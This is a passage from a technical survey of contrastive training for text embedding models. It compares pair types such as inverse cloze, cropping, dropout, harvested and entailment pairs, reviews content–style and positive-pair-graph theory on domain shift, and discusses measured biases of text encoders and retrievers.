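Lee and colleagues introduced the inverse cloze task, which pairs a sentence with the passage around it. In an ordinary cloze test, the reader fills in missing text from its surroundings. In the inverse task, the encoder receives the missing sentence as a mock question and has to pick the passage it came from out of a batch of 4,096. In their example, the sentence says that "they" are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators, and the passage is about zebras. The sentence never mentions zebras, so the encoder has to infer that "they" are probably animals that resemble horses and flee from predators.

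The task becomes much easier if the sentence also stays in the passage, because the encoder can then match words. Lee and colleagues removed it from the passage in 90% of the examples and left it there in the rest. They also tested other rates on a system that retrieves passages for real search questions and extracts answers. Accuracy was almost 10 points lower when they always removed the sentence, apparently because the encoder never learned how useful shared words are. When they never removed it, accuracy was 6 points lower and the results were nearly the same as BM25's, because the encoder learned to rely on shared words.

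Contriever pairs random spans using a method called independent cropping. Both spans come from the same 256-token piece of text, and each covers between 5% and 50% of it. The spans can overlap, which, as Izacard and colleagues point out, encourages exact word matching. In their tests without labelled queries, cropping scored 32.2 overall on retrieval, compared with 25.9 for the inverse cloze task.

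Much of that gap comes from Quora, a duplicate-question task where cropping scored 75.4 and the inverse cloze task 27.6. On the other six datasets listed, cropping averaged 30.0 and the inverse cloze task 27.0, though the inverse cloze task was slightly ahead on two. In the Quora task, the queries and documents are the same kind of text. The inverse cloze task matches a short span with a longer passage, which may prepare an encoder badly for comparing texts of the same kind, whereas cropping draws both halves of a pair in the same way. Izacard and colleagues suggest that this symmetry also makes training with MoCo more stable.

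Randomly deleting words from the crops raised the overall score to 33.8, although deletion had harmed SimCSE. Both the evaluation tasks and the pairs differ. Two crops already differ somewhat in meaning, so a missing word may do little further damage.

*DeCLUTR* (Giorgi, Nitski and colleagues, 2020) draws spans of 32 to 512 tokens from about 498,000 long web documents. Each positive overlaps its anchor, lies next to it or falls inside it, and is usually shorter. Taking two anchors from each document, at least 1,024 tokens apart, greatly improved the embeddings. With 16 documents in a batch, each anchor has 62 negatives, 2 of them from its own document. Those 2 share the anchor's author and source and usually its broad topic, so the encoder needs something more specific to tell them from the positive. Topic or style may be enough to tell the other 60 from the positive, because they come from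 different documents.

DeCLUTR also continues masked language modelling during contrastive training, and the combination did better than either alone. Giorgi and colleagues probed the embeddings for ten linguistic properties, such as sentence length and verb tense. Their larger model averaged 74.7, compared with 74.2 for RoBERTa, the BERT-like model it started from. An encoder that also started from RoBERTa but was trained on labelled entailment data averaged 63.2. Pairs from one document thus seem to let an encoder keep much information about form. However, the choice of pairs may not explain the difference, because the entailment-trained encoder used a classification loss, and Giorgi and colleagues suspect that masked language modelling preserved the information in theirs.

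### Cropping against dropout

Gao and colleagues also tried neighbouring sentences as pairs and reached only 67.1 on STS-B. González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*. They trained the pretrained model MPNet on about 24,000 abstracts from a machine-learning conference, using the same loss and settings for both methods. For crop pairs, they drew two chunks, each of two consecutive sentences, from the same abstract. For dropout pairs, they ran one such chunk through the encoder twice. On 19 tasks from MTEB, a broad benchmark for embeddings, MPNet averaged 38.9 before training, 51.8 after training with cropping and 46.9 after training with dropout. Cropping also scored higher than dropout when they started from BERT (50.2 against 45.2) and from RoBERTa (49.1 against 48.0).

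The two papers' results differ even on sentence similarity. González-Márquez and colleagues' MPNet encoders scored 71.7 on STS-B with crops and 67.9 with dropout. Pairs of passages therefore did about equally well in both papers, and the difference is in the dropout results. The published SimCSE model, trained on dropout pairs from a million Wikipedia sentences, scored 78.6 in the same evaluation. González-Márquez and colleagues suspect that other training choices explain its strength on similarity tasks. On this evidence, cropping is the better general choice, but dropout can still do better on sentence similarity with the right data and settings.

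Dropout beat cropping on only three of the 19 tasks, all of which involve classifying sentiment, in Amazon reviews, film reviews and tweets. The differences are at most two points, but they fit the principle, since two passages from one document usually share a subject and may still express different feelings. Training on crops lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 62.5% on the Amazon reviews and from 52.8% to 49.7% on the tweets. These crops came from scientific abstracts, which contain little sentiment, so crops from reviews might do less harm.

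In another experiment, they removed the transformer and used crop pairs to train only a table with one vector per token, starting from random numbers. They then tested how often a text's ten nearest neighbours gave the right subject category, such as a scientific field or an internet forum, with training and testing on the same collection. The table came within 3.5 points of the fully trained MPNet encoder, which averaged 55.8%. Matching crops therefore seems to require little more than knowing which words occur together. On MTEB tasks from other domains, however, the table trained on conference abstracts scored 13.4 points lower than the MPNet encoder, so the pretrained transformer contributed much more after the shift than before it.

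Methods that cut both texts of a pair from the same document do not require the encoder to ignore topic, author or source. The two texts usually share a subject, tone, spelling convention and formatting, and the encoder can use any of these to help identify the positive among texts from other documents. Researchers use the same effect to build encoders of writing style by training on pairs of texts by the same author.

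### Pairs that people have already made

The two halves of a harvested pair can differ in style because they often serve different purposes. Someone on a forum might type "can a lion catch a zebra" and get a sentence about zebras as part of an answer. One half is then a casual question and the other a careful statement, usually by another person. An encoder has to ignore those differences to match them.

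For E5, Wang and colleagues collected such pairs from seven groups of sources. After filtering, the largest were scientific papers (90 million pairs, such as titles with abstracts), web pages (69 million titles with passages) and Reddit (60 million posts with comments). Wikipedia supplied 24 million section headings with their passages, and the Stack Exchange forums supplied 19 million questions with answers. The rest came from news and smaller datasets. In one Reddit pair, the poster asks what makes a good client, and the comment begins "Respectful of schedules. And pays on time". The two texts share no content words, so word matching doesn't help to pair them.

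Many raw pairs are poor, since a comment may be a joke or a title may not describe its page. Wang and colleagues first applied simple rules, such as removing Reddit comments with a score below 1 and web passages to which a language model assigned very low probability. They then trained a model on the remaining pairs, used it to rank each pair's passage against a million random ones, and kept the pair only if its passage came first or second. This works because networks tend to learn the clean examples in noisy data before they memorise the wrong ones.

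With a million training pairs, filtering raised the average retrieval score from 34.9 to 40.7. Filtering the full dataset raised the score from 50.0 to 51.6, even though it left far fewer pairs to train on. But this kind of filter keeps the pairs that a model can already match, so along with false pairs it is likely to discard some true pairs whose connection is unusual. Those true pairs could have taught the encoder the most about ignoring differences in wording.

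Harvested pairs share more than meaning. A post and its comments share the slang and concerns of one forum, and a title shares key terms with its page. If a batch mixes Reddit with scientific papers, the encoder can rule out many negatives by forum slang alone. E5 puts the label "query:" before one half of each pair and "passage:" before the other, and the loss only compares texts with different labels. The encoder therefore has to place a casual question close to a formal answer, but the loss doesn't directly require it to place two passages in different styles close together.

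Translation pairs express the same meaning in different languages, so they should teach the encoder to ignore which language a text is in. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes encoders trained on about a billion harvested pairs, including 160 million translation pairs, and reports how well different encoders match translated sentences across 112 languages. The mid-sized E5 model scored 68.1, while a multilingual version of Contriever, whose self-supervised pairs came from single documents, scored 37.7. LaBSE, which was trained only on translation pairs, scored 81.1, but on the English part of MTEB it scored 45.2 against 59.5 for the mid-sized E5 model. The encoders also differ in the languages and labelled data they used, so the pairs can't explain all of the differences in score, but the ranking on the translation test matches the prediction.

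### Labelled entailment pairs

In supervised SimCSE, the sentences annotators write determine which differences the encoder learns to ignore. For the zebra sentence, an annotator might write "These animals have good endurance" as the positive and "These animals tire quickly" as the hard negative. The positive changes the wording and drops much of the detail. The hard negative has the same topic as the positive and a similar style, so the encoder has to represent what the sentences claim to tell them apart. This setup scored 86.2 on the STS-B development set, compared with 82.5 for dropout.

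Human involvement alone doesn't explain that result. Gao and colleagues compared several datasets, using 134,000 pairs from each and no hard negatives. Entailment pairs scored 84.1, duplicate questions from Quora 81.8, captions of the same photograph 81.5, and paraphrases from a machine-translation system 79.7. All but the entailment pairs scored lower than dropout, although the dropout encoder trained on a million sentences. Gao and colleagues note that entailment pairs have less word overlap (39%) than the Quora questions (60%) or the machine paraphrases (55%). More overlap makes it easier for the encoder to match pairs by their shared words.

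They also trained the encoder with contradictions as positives, so the loss pulled "good endurance" and "tire quickly" towards the same anchor. The STS-B score was still 77.5. Much of that score therefore seems to come from recognizing a shared subject, and a high score is weak evidence that an encoder distinguishes a claim from its opposite.

### Pair types compared

The table's last column lists the shifts that each kind of pair might help with if the encoder learns to ignore what varies within a pair. These are predictions, and other properties of the data or the pretrained model could matter more.

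| Pair type | What varies | What stays shared | Shift it might help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (self-supervised) | Internal noise in the network | The entire text | None directly |
| Word deletion or synonyms (self-supervised) | A few words, sometimes the meaning | Topic, author, style and most of the wording | Missing words or small changes in vocabulary |
| Crops or neighbouring spans (self-supervised) | Details, length and part of the wording | Topic, author, style, source and often some words | Different excerpts on a familiar topic |
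| Inverse cloze task (self-supervised) | Length and most of the wording | Topic, author, style and source | Short queries for long passages |
| Title and page (weakly supervised) | Length, detail and sentence form | Topic, source and key terms | Keyword queries for full documents |
| Question and answer, or post and comment (weakly supervised) | Wording, purpose and usually author | Topic and online community | Casual queries for more formal text |
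| Translation (weakly supervised) | Language and wording | Meaning and usually register | A change of language |
| Entailment with contradictions as hard negatives (supervised) | Wording and level of detail | Topic and the truth of the claim | New wording for the same claim |

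## When contrastive features should carry over: theory and image experiments

In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) use certain assumptions to prove a result supporting the rule that an encoder ignores whatever varies within its pairs. Other researchers have used graphs to work out when a classifier trained in one domain will also be right in another. Nearly all of these researchers had images in mind and tested on them, so each assumption needs checking before anyone applies the results to text.

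### What the content theorem recovers

The theorem assumes that a fixed function f generates every item x from two blocks of hidden variables, content c and style s, so that x = f(c, s). To make the second item in a pair, one keeps the content, gives new values to a random subset of the style variables, and applies f again. "Content" therefore means only the variables that never change within a pair, and the rest are "style". Content may influence style, just as a legal subject tends to make the wording formal.

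The encoder g minimizes

E ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x̃ is the other half of the pair, and H is the entropy of the embeddings, which is highest when they fill the available space evenly. InfoNCE approaches this combination of alignment and even spread as the number of negatives grows. If the embedding has exactly one dimension per content variable, the best encoder satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. Its embeddings then contain all the content and no information about style beyond what can be inferred from the content.

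An encoder that uses only content can reach the lowest possible loss, because it gives both halves of every pair the same embedding and can still spread the embeddings evenly. Any other encoder with an equally low loss must also give both halves the same embedding. It therefore can't use style, because its output would then differ between the halves of at least some pairs. It can't drop any content either, because it would then have too few varying quantities to fill the embedding space.

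Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. After training with InfoNCE, they predicted each block from the embeddings and measured R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains. When all the variables were independent, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When they added correlations within each block, R² for style rose to 0.37. Content and style were still independent, so the trained encoder must have kept some style that an ideal one would drop. When content also influenced style, R² for style reached 0.80. Part of that is unavoidable because content then partly predicts style.

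### Whether text meets the assumptions

The theorem requires edits that change style but not content. Shifting the colours in a photograph of a kettle doesn't change what it shows, but few edits to text preserve meaning as reliably. A program can switch between British and American spelling, expand contractions or change capitalisation without affecting the meaning, but these are a small part of what people call style. If a stronger edit changes "slower" to "faster" in some pairs, speed counts as style under the theorem's definition, and the ideal encoder discards information about it.

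Every style variable also needs some chance of changing between the two views in a pair. If crops from one document always share an author and a spelling convention, both features count as content, and the ideal encoder keeps them. Dropout pairs use the same text twice, so the entire text counts as content.

If style variables change only in lockstep, the encoder can still retain information about style. Suppose a language model rewrites texts to make positives, and each step up in formality adds one word to the average sentence. Formality and sentence length both vary within pairs, but the difference between them stays fixed, so the encoder can record that difference without penalty. The theorem excludes such cases, but von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that ordinary image edits often change several properties together.

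In their experiments with rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, what the encoder kept depended on the choice of edit. The kind of object never changed within a pair, so it should always have counted as content. Yet when small crops were the only edit, a classifier trained on the embeddings identified the object correctly 14% of the time, which is about chance. The background colour could be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings. Two crops of a picture share a background, and matching backgrounds was apparently enough to find the positive. When the researchers also distorted the colours, accuracy rose to 100%. Crops from documents may fail in the same way, because the encoder could match them by an author's habits or a website's standard phrases.

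Text also fits the theorem's technical conditions poorly. The hidden variables must be continuous, but a sentence either contains a negation or doesn't. Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect that later work could relax this condition. The requirement that f be invertible, so that no item has two possible contents, is harder to relax. The phrase "it doesn't run" violates this requirement because its meaning depends on the product.

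No one knows how many content variables a text has, either, although the theorem requires an embedding of exactly that size. On the artificial data, embeddings that were too small kept only a mixture of the content, while those that were too large also encoded style, because encoding more information raises the entropy. An encoder that produces 768 numbers may well have more dimensions than a text has content variables.

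Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only changes of style. If new texts differ from the old ones only in variables that the training pairs varied, their embeddings still depend on content alone, so a classifier that relies on content should keep working. Texts on a new subject can have content outside the range of the training data, which the theorem doesn't cover. Discarding style can also reduce accuracy when style helps to predict the label, as it does when identifying an author.

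### Texts as points in a graph

A different theory needs no division into content and style. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, treat every possible training item as a point in a graph. The weight of the link between two points is the probability that the two items form a positive pair. Two passages cropped from the same review have a link, while a kettle review and a tax ruling have almost none. Two complaints about different kettles may have no direct link but still connect through a chain of similar texts.

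HaoChen and colleagues analyse a relative of InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

The encoder f produces the embeddings, x⁺ is the positive of x, x⁻ is a random item, and the dots denote dot products. Lowering the loss raises the dot products of positive pairs and moves those of random pairs towards zero. HaoChen and colleagues proved that minimizing the loss amounts to approximating the graph's table of link weights, suitably scaled, by the dot products of the embeddings. If each embedding has k numbers, the best approximation uses the scaled table's k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here assigns one number to every item, and its eigenvalue is large if strongly linked items get similar numbers. An encoder whose embeddings have few dimensions therefore keeps only the broadest divisions in the graph.

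They also proved a bound on the error of linear probes. Let α be the lowest error rate achievable when predicting an item's class from its edited version, and let ρ measure how strongly the items within each cluster are linked. If k is more than twice the number of clusters, the probe's error is at most of the order of α/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. So the edits should rarely make an item's class hard to identify, but should link the items within each cluster well. The bound assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data.

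The graph contains every item that could occur, not only those in the training set. In a real collection, hardly any two documents would yield an identical passage, so a graph of the collection alone would have almost no links between documents. The theory relies on the neural network to make up for these missing links by giving similar passages similar representations.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Separability*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) renamed the structure the "positive-pair graph" so that it would also cover methods such as SimCSE. Self-supervised SimCSE is an extreme case because it uses dropout to pair each sentence only with itself, which leaves no links between different sentences. All the graph's eigenvalues are then equal, so it gives no basis for preferring one arrangement of the sentences over another.

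### A worked case with two classes and two domains

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) extended the graph account to distribution shift, using the example of sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. The same arithmetic applies to product reviews. Suppose we train an encoder on unlabelled complaints and praise about video games and kettles. We then train a classifier to separate complaints from praise using only labelled game reviews, and apply it to kettle reviews.

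The weights in this example are illustrative. Each of the four kinds of text has a link of weight 0.6 to itself. Let a be the weight of the link between texts of the same class in different domains, such as a game complaint and a kettle complaint. Let b be the weight between different classes in the same domain, such as a kettle complaint and kettle praise, and let c be the weight when both differ. The table lists the graph's four eigenvectors, with the sign each gives to each kind of text and its eigenvalue for two sets of weights.

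| Feature | Game complaint | Game praise | Kettle complaint | Kettle praise | Eigenvalue | a = 0.2, b = 0.15, c = 0.05 | a = 0.05, b = 0.2, c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | 0.6 + a + b + c | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | 0.6 + a − b − c | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | 0.6 + b − a − c | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | + | − | − | + | 0.6 + c − a − b | 0.3 | 0.5 |

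An encoder that outputs three numbers per text keeps the three features with the largest eigenvalues. Each number is the feature's sign in the table times the square root of its eigenvalue. With a = 0.2, b = 0.15 and c = 0.05, the encoder keeps the constant, class and domain features. The class feature is 0.77 for complaints and −0.77 for praise, whatever the product. The domain feature is the same for all game reviews, so the classifier has to use the class feature, and it labels every kettle review correctly.

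The other set of weights could arise from comparison pages that praise one product and criticise the other. Two passages from such a page might be kettle praise and a game complaint, which strengthens c. The class feature now has the smallest eigenvalue, so the encoder drops it and keeps the interaction feature, which is positive for game complaints and kettle praise. This feature separates complaints from praise perfectly on game reviews, but its signs are reversed on kettle reviews, so the classifier gets every kettle review wrong, and testing it on more game reviews would not reveal the problem.

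A longer embedding wouldn't solve this. With four numbers, the encoder keeps both class and interaction, which agree on games and disagree on kettles. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary as far as possible from both groups of game reviews. Its score for a kettle complaint is proportional to the class eigenvalue minus the interaction eigenvalue, which is 2(a − c). Here that difference is −0.2, so the classifier still mislabels the complaint. In this small case, transfer depends on whether a is larger than c, and b has no effect.

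HaoChen and colleagues (2022) proved a similar but much more general result. It requires links across domains to be stronger within a class than between classes, by a constant factor (they suggest eight). It places no such requirement on b. It also needs a slightly different classifier, built from the average embedding of each class with a correction for how the embeddings vary overall.

An image classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs can also do so in sketches, and one trained to tell photographs from sketches using images of cats can also do so with images of dogs. The condition can explain both results because it leaves b out of the comparison. If transfer required a to be larger than b, only one of these could work on the same graph, because swapping class and domain swaps a and b.

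None of this requires the encoder to remove information about the domain. With the favourable weights, the cosine similarity is 0.52 between a game complaint and a kettle complaint, and 0.43 between a kettle complaint and kettle praise. A linear classifier can disregard the domain feature, but cosine similarity includes it. A search for texts similar to a kettle complaint would therefore rank game complaints only a little above kettle praise. This makes the theory more encouraging for classification than for retrieval that ranks texts directly by cosine similarity.

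### Tests of the graph account

Shen and colleagues trained contrastive image encoders on unlabelled pictures from two domains, then fine-tuned them with labels from only one. On DomainNet, which has the same classes in four visual styles, accuracy in the other domain averaged 44.9%. Another method, which trains features to make the domain hard to identify, reached 45.8%. Yet the domain was easier to identify from the contrastive features, where a classifier had an error rate of 8%, against 14% for the other method's features. The directions that separated classes were nearly perpendicular to those that separated domains, much as in the favourable worked case.

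They estimated the strength of each link from how often a classifier confused two groups of edited pictures. A formula based on the ratios a/c and b/c explained 78% of the variation in accuracy across 12 combinations of domains, and a/c mattered far more than b/c. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the formula has two fitted numbers and there are only 12 points. In a better test, they trained on a subset of pictures chosen to weaken the links between domains, which lowered accuracy in the new domain by 4% to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size.

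When Shen and colleagues added unlabelled pictures from more domains, average accuracy on DomainNet rose from 44.9% to 51.7%. The added domains may have linked the original two, which would explain why broad training data help. But the extra pictures also made the training set larger, so the experiment doesn't show why accuracy rose.

In all these experiments, the encoder was trained on unlabelled pictures from the domain it was later tested on, so they don't test zero-shot transfer. The setting is still realistic for a firm that can train on its own contracts. Shen and colleagues also proved their main theorem only for a very regular random graph, in which every item is equally common, and they describe the setup as highly stylized.

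### A price for the shift

The graph account predicts whether a classifier will transfer but doesn't say how much accuracy a given shift might cost. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, set out to limit that cost. They consider a classifier that compares a text's embedding with the average embedding of each class. Its loss on shifted data depends on the contrastive loss from training and on a term for the shift, whose size is at most

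2LRε

Here L is the maximum rate at which the classification loss can change, R is the maximum length of an embedding, and ε is the furthest any class average moves between the training data and the new data. The penalty therefore grows at most in proportion to the shift. The paper's formulas subtract this term, which would make a large shift look helpful. But Alvandi and Rezaei describe it as a penalty, and a worst-case limit has to add it.

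For embeddings of length one and the usual logistic loss, L and R are both at most 1. If the class averages move by 0.1, the loss can rise by up to 0.2. Guessing between two equally likely classes gives a loss of 0.69, so after a move of about 0.35 the bound no longer guarantees that the classifier beats guessing, although it may do much better than the bound.

For classes that were absent from training, the paper adds a penalty proportional to the distance between the new class's average embedding and the nearest weighted mixture of the old classes' averages. The penalty should therefore be small for a new kind of complaint that resembles a blend of familiar ones, but it could be large for one unlike any of them.

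These results rest on an older model in which the two halves of a pair are independent draws from the same hidden class. Text pairs violate that assumption, because two crops from one kettle review are much more alike than two random complaints. Image pairs violate it too, which is partly why HaoChen and colleagues built their graph in 2021. Also, ε depends on the finished encoder, so a developer can't use the bound to predict which pairs would keep the class averages from shifting.

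Alvandi and Rezaei tested their account only on images. On small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the class averages moved. Results were less regular on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, listed here from smallest to largest shift. For self-supervised features, accuracy on two-class tasks fell steadily across these from 81.5% to 66.4%. On the full seven-class task, however, it was 31.3%, 25.1%, 50.0% and 26.0%, highest on cartoons despite their having the second-largest shift.

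### What the image experiments found

Direct comparisons of training methods on images date mostly from 2022. Shi and colleagues used pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. In the old data, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a plane, so a network could classify the photograph from the digit alone. In the new data, digits and photographs were paired at random. The table gives accuracy at classifying the photograph, the harder feature. The last column is the result after subtracting the head bias, which is the gain from retraining the probe.

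| Training method | Retrained probe | Head bias | Old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 86.1 | 34.8 | 51.3 |
| Autoencoder | 79.9 | 29.3 | 50.6 |
| Supervised | 51.5 | 0.8 | 50.7 |

The supervised encoder kept almost no information about the photograph, presumably because the digit was enough to predict the label. The self-supervised encoders kept much more, but using that information required training a new probe on labelled new data. With the old probe, all three methods did about as well as guessing, because the probe had learned to use the digit.

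The 86.1 average can't be attributed to the contrastive loss alone. Of the three self-supervised methods behind it, only SimCLR uses negatives. It scored 85.8, while SimSiam and BYOL scored 87.8 and 84.8. Autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing their input, came fairly close. All of these methods train without labels, so a feature that happens to predict the label can't keep the model from learning other features.

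On more realistic shifts, the advantage was smaller and sometimes reversed. With retrained probes, self-supervised features reached 89.8% accuracy on tissue scans from a new hospital, against 86.8% for supervised ones. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 29.6% for self-supervised features and 35.6% for supervised ones. When Shi and colleagues selected the training images so that location predicted the label perfectly, self-supervised features were more accurate on both datasets, by 7.5 points on the scans and 1.2 on the satellite images.

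CLIP, an OpenAI model trained contrastively on 400 million images and their captions, was far more robust than earlier models to new kinds of pictures. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, Taori and colleagues' term for accuracy on new data beyond what accuracy on the old data predicts.

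To isolate the effect of captions, they first recovered the original captions for 463,622 pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. They trained one group of models on the captions and another on the class labels. On most of the new test sets, the two groups followed the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. They then examined the effect of the loss by evaluating models trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which they group together as contrastive methods. These models had little or no effective robustness.

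Changing the data made a large difference. A model trained with CLIP's method on about 15 million varied pictures from the photo site Flickr scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. Fang and colleagues compared it with a model trained with SimCLR on the pictures alone and then fine-tuned on the 1.7 million whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. The second model scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, so the size of the dataset didn't explain the difference either. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training pictures accounted for nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

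This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' findings. Training without labels can preserve useful features, but robustness without any labelled new data seems to depend more on what data the encoder and the classifier were trained on.

### What may not carry over to text

The theories assume an encoder can place items wherever the loss is lowest, so they leave out the effect of pretraining. A language model trained on complaints about thousands of products may group game and kettle complaints together even if no training pair links them. The graph could therefore underestimate how well text features transfer. It could also overestimate transfer if contrastive training is too short or too weak to undo a pattern learned in pretraining.

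Crops may produce less favourable links in text than in images. A small crop of a photograph can leave only a patch of fur or a few lines that might belong to many pictures. A kettle review, by contrast, tends to mention kettles throughout and often mixes praise with complaints, which makes b large and a small. Sentences such as "It broke after a week and nobody answered my emails" could connect complaints about different products, but their frequency depends on the collection. In principle, researchers could estimate a and c for text as Shen and colleagues did for images, by measuring how often a classifier confuses passages from different groups.

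The distinction between content and style is also less stable in text than in images. Discarding colour rarely harms an image classifier, since a kettle can be any colour. But wording can signal sarcasm, and it provides most of the evidence about who or what wrote a text. Learning to ignore differences in wording could therefore improve a search engine but make a detector of machine-written text ineffective.

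Fang and colleagues' finding that varied training data made CLIP robust is the hardest to apply directly to text, because a text encoder learns from both its pretraining text and its contrastive pairs. Either could provide similar variety. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary the pairs while keeping the pretrained model fixed, and then do the reverse.

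## What trained text encoders still respond to besides meaning

Researchers test what a trained encoder ignores by changing one property of a text, keeping the meaning as constant as they can, and measuring how much the embedding or a search ranking changes. They have found that text encoders respond to exact wording, the position of a fact in a document, whether a person or a language model wrote the text, and possibly sentence length. Several of these responses come from the pairs used in training.

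### Sentence length and shared words

The two copies in a SimCSE dropout pair have the same length, while a negative usually has a different one. A transformer receives the position of each token, so the encoder could use length to find the positive. In *ESimCSE*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the published self-supervised SimCSE model, using seven similarity datasets. On a 100-point scale, the model's similarity scores exceeded human ratings by an average of 18.2 points for sentence pairs whose lengths differed by three or less, and by 16.3 points for the other pairs.

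That gap of 1.84 points is weak evidence for a length bias. It comes almost entirely from two datasets, where the gap exceeds 7 points. On the other five, the average gap is slightly reversed. The test also compares different sentences instead of changing the length of one, so pairs of similar length may differ from the rest in other ways.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues repeated random words or pieces of words in one copy of each pair ("I like like this apple"), which changes the length but hardly the meaning. Repeating words raised the correlation on the STS-B development set from 82.5 to 84.1. In their full method, which repeats word pieces and adds a queue of negatives, the average length gap fell to 0.71, but mainly because gaps in opposite directions now cancel out. The average size of the gap, ignoring direction, is 3.2 points both before and after.

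Wu and colleagues also tried putting sentences of similar length in the same batch, so that length would no longer identify the positive. Scores ranged from 81.9 to 83.0, about the same as with ordinary batches. They suggest that these batches offered too little variety. Another possibility is that repetition helps for reasons unrelated to length.

In a cleaner test, researchers paired each of 100 sentences with another that shared 13% to 17% of its tokens, then changed only one thing, repeating the shared words in the second sentence. SimCSE's similarity scores rose by 0.68 points, compared with only 0.05 for the encoder trained with repetition. This fits the rule that an encoder learns to ignore what varies within its training pairs.

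Shared words are a more obvious clue than length. In *DebCSE*, Miao, Du and Zhang (2023) measured word overlap as the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer sentence.

| Training pairs | Overlap with positive | Overlap with negative |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout pairs (self-supervised) | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Labelled entailment pairs (supervised) | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| DebCSE pairs | 0.56 | 0.21 |

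Counting shared words is enough to solve the dropout task almost every time, but it helps much less with the labelled pairs. Miao and colleagues tried to imitate the labelled pairs without labels. They made candidate positives by summarising sentences or machine-translating them into another language and back, and favoured candidates with different wording and similar meaning. For negatives, they favoured sentences with similar wording and different meaning. Their encoder's average correlation on the seven similarity datasets was 80.3, compared with 76.3 for SimCSE. It fell to 78.8 without the new positives and to 79.0 without the new negatives. These gains suggest that the word overlap in dropout pairs does harm, but Miao and colleagues didn't test directly whether their encoder relies less on shared words.

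### Which words count most

In *TSDAE*, Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2021) took pairs of related forum questions, tweets or paper titles and deleted one word at a time from either text. The word whose removal lowered the pair's cosine similarity most was usually a noun, and rarely a preposition or a word such as "the".

Wang, Reimers and Gurevych found much the same focus on nouns in every method they tried, including self-supervised SimCSE, BERT-flow and an encoder trained on labelled pairs. Their own encoder, which learns to reconstruct sentences with 60% of their words deleted, showed it too, so the focus doesn't require a contrastive loss. They warn that encoders trained without labels might do poorly on tasks where nouns aren't the critical words. Sentiment classification is a likely example, since "a brilliant film" and "a dreadful film" share their only noun.

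Contrastive training does seem to change how strongly an encoder weights individual words. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, estimated each word's contribution with integrated gradients, a method that gradually replaces blank input with the real words and adds up the resulting changes in the embedding. They compared the contributions with each word's information gain:

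KL(w) = Σᵥ P(v|w) · log [ P(v|w) / P(v) ]

Here P(v) is how frequent word v is overall, and P(v|w) is how frequent it is in sentences that contain w. If "music" makes up 0.1% of all words but 5% of the words in sentences with "guitar", it adds 0.05 × log 50, or about 0.20, to the information gain of "guitar". The gain of "the" is close to zero because word frequencies in sentences with "the" are close to the overall frequencies.

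Information gain measures how much the distribution of words that occur with a given word differs from the distribution across the whole collection. It explained none of the variation in word contributions when BERT's [CLS] token served as the embedding, but 32% after self-supervised SimCSE training and 31% after supervised SimCSE training. Kurita and colleagues give a theoretical reason. A positive tends to contain words that often occur with the anchor's words, while a negative contains words typical of the whole collection. Words with high information gain are therefore the most useful for telling positives from negatives.

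The pretrained model can already have much of this weighting, though. Information gain explained 24% for BERT's averaged token vectors before further training and 23% for Sentence-BERT, although contributions rose more steeply with information gain after training. Kurita and colleagues didn't test retrieval models.

This weighting could be a weakness after a distribution shift, because a word's information gain depends on the collection. The word "patient" helps distinguish one news story from another, but it is of little use for distinguishing hospital notes, since nearly all of them contain it. An encoder that learned its word weights from news may therefore rate two hospital notes as highly similar because both contain "patient". Kurita and colleagues found similar weighting on several datasets but didn't test whether it causes errors in a new domain.

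### Short, early and literal matches

In search, a passage can resemble a query without answering it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built tests from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts. Each fact became a question, such as who published a certain video game, and exactly one sentence in the article contained the answer. For each of 250 questions, they made two documents that differed in one property and compared their scores. In the following tests, both documents contain the answer.

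| Property | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Answer sentence first | Answer sentence last |
| Literal match | Same form of the name as the query | Another form of the name |
| Length | Answer sentence alone | Answer sentence followed by other text |
| Repetition | Extra sentences that mention the name | Extra sentences that don't |

Most of the retrievers were trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Their preferences were very consistent. For literal matches, the average difference in score was about 14 times its standard error for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 17 times for Dragon+. There were 250 questions, so the average difference was roughly as large as the standard deviation of the differences across questions.

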